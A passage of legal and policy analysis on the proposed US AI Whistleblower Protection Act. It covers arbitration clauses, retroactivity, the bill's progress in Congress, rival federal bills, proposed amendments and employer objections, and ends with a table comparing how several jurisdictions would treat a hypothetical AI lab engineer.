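Even a complete ban on arbitration would cover only claims under the bill. The lab could still send claims under section 1102.5 or SB 53 to an arbitrator, and the arbitrator's findings might then defeat the federal claim, as happened in Karl Hansen's case.

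### Contracts signed before the law

Almost every current AI employee with an arbitration clause signed it before Congress acted. Congress could still void those clauses, because the Constitution's ban on impairing contracts applies only to the states. But the bill does not specify when it starts to apply or whether it covers existing contracts.

If a lab dismissed an employee after the bill became law, a court would probably apply section 3(c) even to an arbitration clause signed years earlier. After 2010, most courts enforced older clauses against SOX plaintiffs, whose employers could say they had expected to arbitrate SOX claims. The lab's employee would have a better argument, because the lab could not have relied on arbitrating a claim that Congress had not yet created. Congress could remove the doubt by copying the 2022 harassment law, which applies to any dispute or claim that arises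 after its enactment, regardless of when the employee signed.

If the bill became law in December 2026, it would not apply to the engineer's dismissal in March. In Landgraf v. USI Film Products (1994), the Supreme Court refused to apply new rights to damages and a jury trial to harassment that had already happened, because Congress had not clearly made those rights apply to past conduct. But the bill also protects former employees from later retaliation, so it could apply if the lab blacklisted the engineer in 2027 over the same email.

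### The bill's progress in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and the House version to the education and workforce committee. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written to the Senate committee's chairman in support. Bullock and Arnold thought at the time that the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because industry had offered no substantial resistance.

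A year later neither chamber had passed Grassley's bill. In June 2026 he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so an amendment to it does not need its own floor vote. Grassley's original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

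In late September Grassley also tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop. Legal 500 reports the attempt but does not name an objector. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked efforts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but it is not clear whether Grassley's was one of them.

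The defence bill was still under negotiation at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add limits on selling AI chips to China, which House leaders of both parties supported. The whistleblower amendment does not appear to have secured a place in the final text. If Congress leaves it out, S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 will expire with this Congress on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a House and Senate that Democrats control.

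### The rival bills

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, also included whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues count it among the proposals that would bar arbitration clauses signed in advance, though they rate it below Grassley's bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its authors later divided the draft among House committees and introduced its safety rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The duties Saxena describes in that bill cover published information, risk plans, incident reports and outside review, but not protection for employees.

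The draft could also weaken employees' existing protections. For three years, it would override state laws on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office said that it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If that removed SB 53's whistleblower chapter and Congress didn't replace it, a safety tester in California who reported a danger that broke no law would lose protection. Section 1102.5, a general employment law, would probably survive. Lau and colleagues note that in November Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

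### What supporters want to change

Gitau and colleagues propose more than a dozen changes to Grassley's bill. The most important concerns the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Federal employees need only report the danger, but an AI worker would also have to report that the company had handled it badly, and the company could point to any response, however superficial, as a defence. The reasonable-belief standard softens this requirement, since the employee need not prove that the response was inadequate. But it doesn't help an employee who raises the alarm on the day a test fails, before the company has had time to respond. Deleting the phrase would protect that employee.

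Another gap affects outside evaluators. The bill would protect a researcher at an independent testing firm from retaliation by the firm, but not by the lab whose model the firm tested, and the lab could retaliate by cutting off the researcher's access. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. They would also cover violations of state AI laws, which the bill leaves out, so an employee who reported only a breach of SB 53 would not have to find a matching federal rule.

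Several proposals copy existing protections, such as California's 90-day presumption of retaliation, temporary court orders, and the SEC's ban on contracts that discourage reports. Another would stop a company from withdrawing a whistleblower's visa support as punishment, and would let the worker stay while the case continued. This would help the group whose losses Judge Orrick thought money could not repair. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosures if official channels had failed or the danger was imminent, much as the EU directive does.

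The proposed changes also include fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, and prison terms for managers who deliberately retaliate. For a lab with revenue of $20 billion, the fine could reach $200 million, more than 50 times the most the engineer could recover under the bill. Fines that large would deter retaliation better than double back pay, but they would probably also lead the industry to resist, which it has not done so far. None of the changes addresses the arbitration wording or contracts already signed. A sentence on each would settle the two questions most likely to delay an employee's case.

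### What employers object to

Employers have mostly questioned the bill's breadth rather than opposed it outright. Fisher Phillips warns that companies may face complaints about biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards and other "subjective concerns", and will have to keep more internal messages as evidence. It suggests that industry groups press Congress on whether the bill should cover every employer that uses AI tools or only the companies that develop them.

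The objection about breadth is fair. The bill excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors, but it would cover a hospital or bank that builds its own system. But such a company would only have to refrain from punishing reasonable reports, and the danger reported must still be substantial and specific. A biased algorithm would qualify more easily as a violation of discrimination law, which already forbids retaliation.

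The other concern is that an overly broad law could let a resentful employee hand technical trade secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold acknowledge this risk but think the bill avoids it by protecting only reports made to officials or within the company.

### The invented engineer under each law

The table applies each law to the engineer's two possible emails, assuming the engineer worked in that jurisdiction and the law was in force at the time.

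| Law | "These results frighten me" | "The report says the model passed, and it failed" | Can the lab insist on arbitration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU minimum | Only if the engineer could suspect a breach of EU law | Yes, if the report misled consumers | No |
| Ireland | Yes, if harm to people seemed likely | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if harm to people seemed likely | Yes | No, for claims under the 1996 Act |
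| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the lab was neglecting a substantial and specific danger | Yes, because federal law forbids deceiving customers | Very probably not |
| California | Only if SB 53 covers the engineer and the danger is catastrophic | Yes | Yes |

The federal bill would fit the first email best. The lab planned to release the model without disclosing the failed tests, so it was arguably already failing to respond to the danger, and it would not matter that the engineer worked on the advertising team.

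A public hearing does not guarantee a better result for the employee. If the email contributed to the dismissal but a genuine round of cuts was the main reason, a London tribunal would reject the whistleblowing claim, while a California arbitrator might well have to uphold it under section 1102.6.

The deadlines abroad are also short. In London, the engineer dismissed on 13 March 2026 would have had until 20 March to ask for their salary to continue and until 12 June to start a claim, with extra time for compulsory conciliation.
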